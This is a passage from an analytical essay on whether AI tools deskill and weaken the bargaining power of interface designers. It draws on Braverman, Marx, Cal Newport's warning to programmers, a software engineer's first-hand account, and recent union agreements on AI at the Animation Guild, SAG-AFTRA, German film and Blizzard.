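Managers can also replace a disputed standard with a number. Suppose the pharmacy chain decides that the best screen is the one that gets the most patients to press "Reorder". Software could generate forty screens, test them on patients and pick a winner without asking a designer. The winning screen might mislead patients into thinking their medicine is on its way. People would still disagree about whether it was good, but the chain would no longer need anyone to settle the argument. So this difference between designers and machinists lasts only while employers want qualities in a design that they can't easily measure.

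### Designers who work for themselves

A freelancer can benefit from AI in a way that an employee on a fixed salary cannot. If she charges by the project and finishes in half the time, she earns twice as much per hour, at least until her clients expect a lower price. She may also have a reputation that a cheaper rival cannot match.

An independent designer does not necessarily have much power. AGD (2026) says self-employed designers mostly negotiate alone and face standard contracts from global clients. They usually sign over all rights to a design, with no time limit and no share of later income. Organisations that collect licence fees for artists offer little help to interface designers, because interface designs are built into software that such licences largely do not cover.

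Under German law, unions or associations can negotiate collective agreements for a category of self-employed people who depend on clients so heavily that they resemble employees. A designer who gets nearly all her work from one agency may be in this category. She owns her computer and has no boss, but the agency can dictate her rates, deadlines and choice of tool almost as easily as an employer could.

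Reputation can also outlast the work that earned it. Anderson and colleagues summarise Benjamin Anderson's study of craft coffee and beer companies, which argues that firms sell an image of artisanal mastery while organising much of the work on Taylor's principles. A design studio could similarly trade on its founder's name while juniors correct AI-generated layouts.

### Marx on machines and bargaining power

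Marx's account of technology fits designers better than Braverman's in some ways, because it depends less on how managers organise the work. Marx thought new machinery came out of conflict between employers and workers, and that investment tended to go to machines that made workers easier to replace. Qin and Cheon explain that early manufacturers relied on craft workers who knew things their managers did not. Once machines embodied that knowledge, employers could replace one worker with another, and the workers lost bargaining power. By this reasoning, AI can reduce a designer's bargaining power even if she pays for access to it herself, a supplier owns it and her job has grown.

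It is hard to show that employers choose technology to gain control over workers. A tool that lets the pharmacy chain hire cheaper designers saves money and weakens the existing ones at the same time. To separate the two motives, researchers would need a case in which employers rejected an equally good or cheaper tool because it left designers with more control. Noble's study of record-playback came close, but there is no known comparable study of AI design tools. Employers who demand AI even when it slows people down don't settle the question, because they may only be following fashion. Qin and Cheon also cite Thompson's view that control is rarely the stated purpose of new technology but often an unstated reason for buying it, which may be right but is hard to test.

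### Newport's warning to programmers

In *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling*, the computer scientist Cal Newport applies Braverman's argument to programmers. He is responding to Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, who had described running five copies of it at once, checking their work and sending them back to improve it. Newport fears that if programming becomes managing agents, there will be fewer jobs and lower pay, because that takes much less skill than writing good code. He accepts that AI tools are useful to programmers, but doubts that handing over whole tasks is just the natural next step.

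Newport assumes that managing agents takes little skill. One of his readers disagrees, arguing that it is hard to specify software that people can maintain and expand, so engineers who can direct many agents well will be in demand and earn more. Autor and Thompson's model allows for either outcome.

Translating a program into instructions for a processor normally preserves what the programmer wrote, whereas asking an AI for "a screen for reordering medicines" leaves it to decide most of what patients will see. This difference weakens another reader's suggestion that AI is only the next step after programmers' move from assembly language, the low-level instructions that a processor follows, to languages such as Python. The reader asks whether programmers lost skill in that move. The comparison fits better if the designer has already worked out the screen in detail and asks the AI only to build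 it.

A third reader largely agrees with Newport but doubts that programmers can do anything about it. Each programmer gains an advantage by using agents, so all of them will use agents unless they act together, and designers face the same problem.

*Stack Underflow*, in The New Atlantis, is a first-hand account by a software engineer with more than a decade of experience. Managers at the engineer's large technology company told staff to build AI into their work and warned them not to fall behind if they wanted to keep their jobs. The engineer later took a coding test, partly for fun, and gave up, able to explain the solution but no longer able to write it. Casner's pilots showed nearly the opposite pattern, retaining more of their manual skill than their mental skill. One person's abandoned test is weak evidence, but it suggests that people who delegate execution may keep more of their understanding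 of the work than of their ability to do it. The engineer expects AI to improve fast enough to make the lost skill largely irrelevant, but thinks the best engineers will be those who understand the underlying code.

Newport also notes that Cherny probably owns a good deal of stock in Anthropic, which both employs programmers and sells the tool that could replace them. The pharmacy chain only buys such tools, so it has no reason to keep using one that produces worse screens at a higher cost, unless its managers can't tell that it does.

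### What collective agreements have changed

Marx also thought that organised workers could influence which technologies employers adopted and how they used them. By late 2026, several unions in creative industries had negotiated terms on AI.

| Agreement | Workers | Main terms on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Animation Guild and Hollywood studios, December 2024 | Animation workers, including storyboard artists and colour designers | Written notice, consultation, and the chance to identify alternative tools without generative AI |
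| German film and television, March 2025 to June 2026 | Actors at companies bound by the agreement | Binding rules on generative AI in film productions |
| SAG-AFTRA and Hollywood studios, June 2026 | Film and television actors | AI performers only if they bring "significant additional value" |
| CWA and Blizzard Entertainment, September 2026 | Nearly 1,900 video game workers | The company must discuss, evaluate and bargain over the use of AI |

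The animators' agreement is especially relevant to designers because it covers people who draw for a living. It includes terms on notice, consultation and alternative tools, according to Cartoon Brew. Members did not win the right to refuse to use AI or to keep their work out of training data, according to Best of AI's *Animation Guild Ratifies Contract Despite AI Fears* (2024). The Los Angeles Times' *Animation Guild ratifies contract with Hollywood studios despite AI concerns* (2024) reports that three members of the union's negotiating committee opposed the deal over AI, but 76.1% of voters approved it. The union's representative said in TheWrap's *Animation Guild Ratifies New Contract With Studios and Streamers* that the union would also lobby for new laws and tax incentives.

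Actors won firmer limits on AI. Produktionsallianz's *Der KI-Tarifvertrag für die Film- und Fernsehbranche* (2025) describes the German agreement as the first of its kind in the country's film industry. Dalton (2026), in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, reports that more than 90% of voting members approved the American contract. The American contract's test of "significant additional value" is vague, but the union expects it and a provision for arbitration to confine AI performers to a few unusual cases, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. It is fairly clear whom a digital copy of an actor replaces, because her face and voice identify her, whereas a generated screen may replace the work of a designer whom nobody can name.

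The new contracts at Blizzard, which Microsoft owns, cover game designers and environment artists. *After Years Of Company Stalling, Blizzard Workers Win Mega-Contract* (Grayson, 2026) describes two years of bargaining in which the company resisted putting even long-standing benefits in writing. CWA, the union, says laid-off workers can claim open jobs at Blizzard for 14 months and receive four extra weeks of severance pay. Microsoft had announced 3,200 job cuts in its games division in July, so these rights may matter to members sooner than the clause on AI. The duty to bargain gives workers a say before the company decides but does not necessarily let them block the decision.

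A collective pay agreement has covered German designers since 1977, including self-employed designers who resemble employees. AGD, which negotiated it, said in June 2026 that the current version was more than five years old and that it could report no resulting change in pay. That version therefore predates the image generators of 2022. The agreement cannot bind foreign platforms, so AGD wants the government to consider a statutory scale of fees, like the one German courts use to pay expert witnesses.

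D&AD reports that most brands and agencies worry about the ethics of AI but have no written rules of their own. Existing agreements mainly give workers notice, a chance to object and some protection if they lose their jobs. Those terms could slow a fall in bargaining power, but they do not require employers to give designers time to draw, so they do little to prevent a loss of skill.

### When the comparison holds

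Braverman's argument fits a designer at an agency that produces supermarket banners. Her manager chooses the AI tool and sets a daily quota. Every banner follows a template, so a lower-paid worker can check most of them against a list. The agency can train her replacement in a week, and no union or professional rule limits what it asks of her. The argument applies even though the agency rents its AI model and she liked the tool when it arrived. A freelancer who depended on that agency for most of her income would be in much the same position.

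The comparison with craft workers holds best when a designer's work repeats, someone without her skill can tell whether it is acceptable, another person controls her pace and pay, and she is easy to replace. A well-known illustrator with many clients meets few of these conditions. The pharmacy designer falls in between while she still helps to decide how reordering works. Her job could become much more like the banner designer's, even without any improvement in AI, if the chain standardized its layouts, judged each screen by the number of reorders and started sending her work as tickets.
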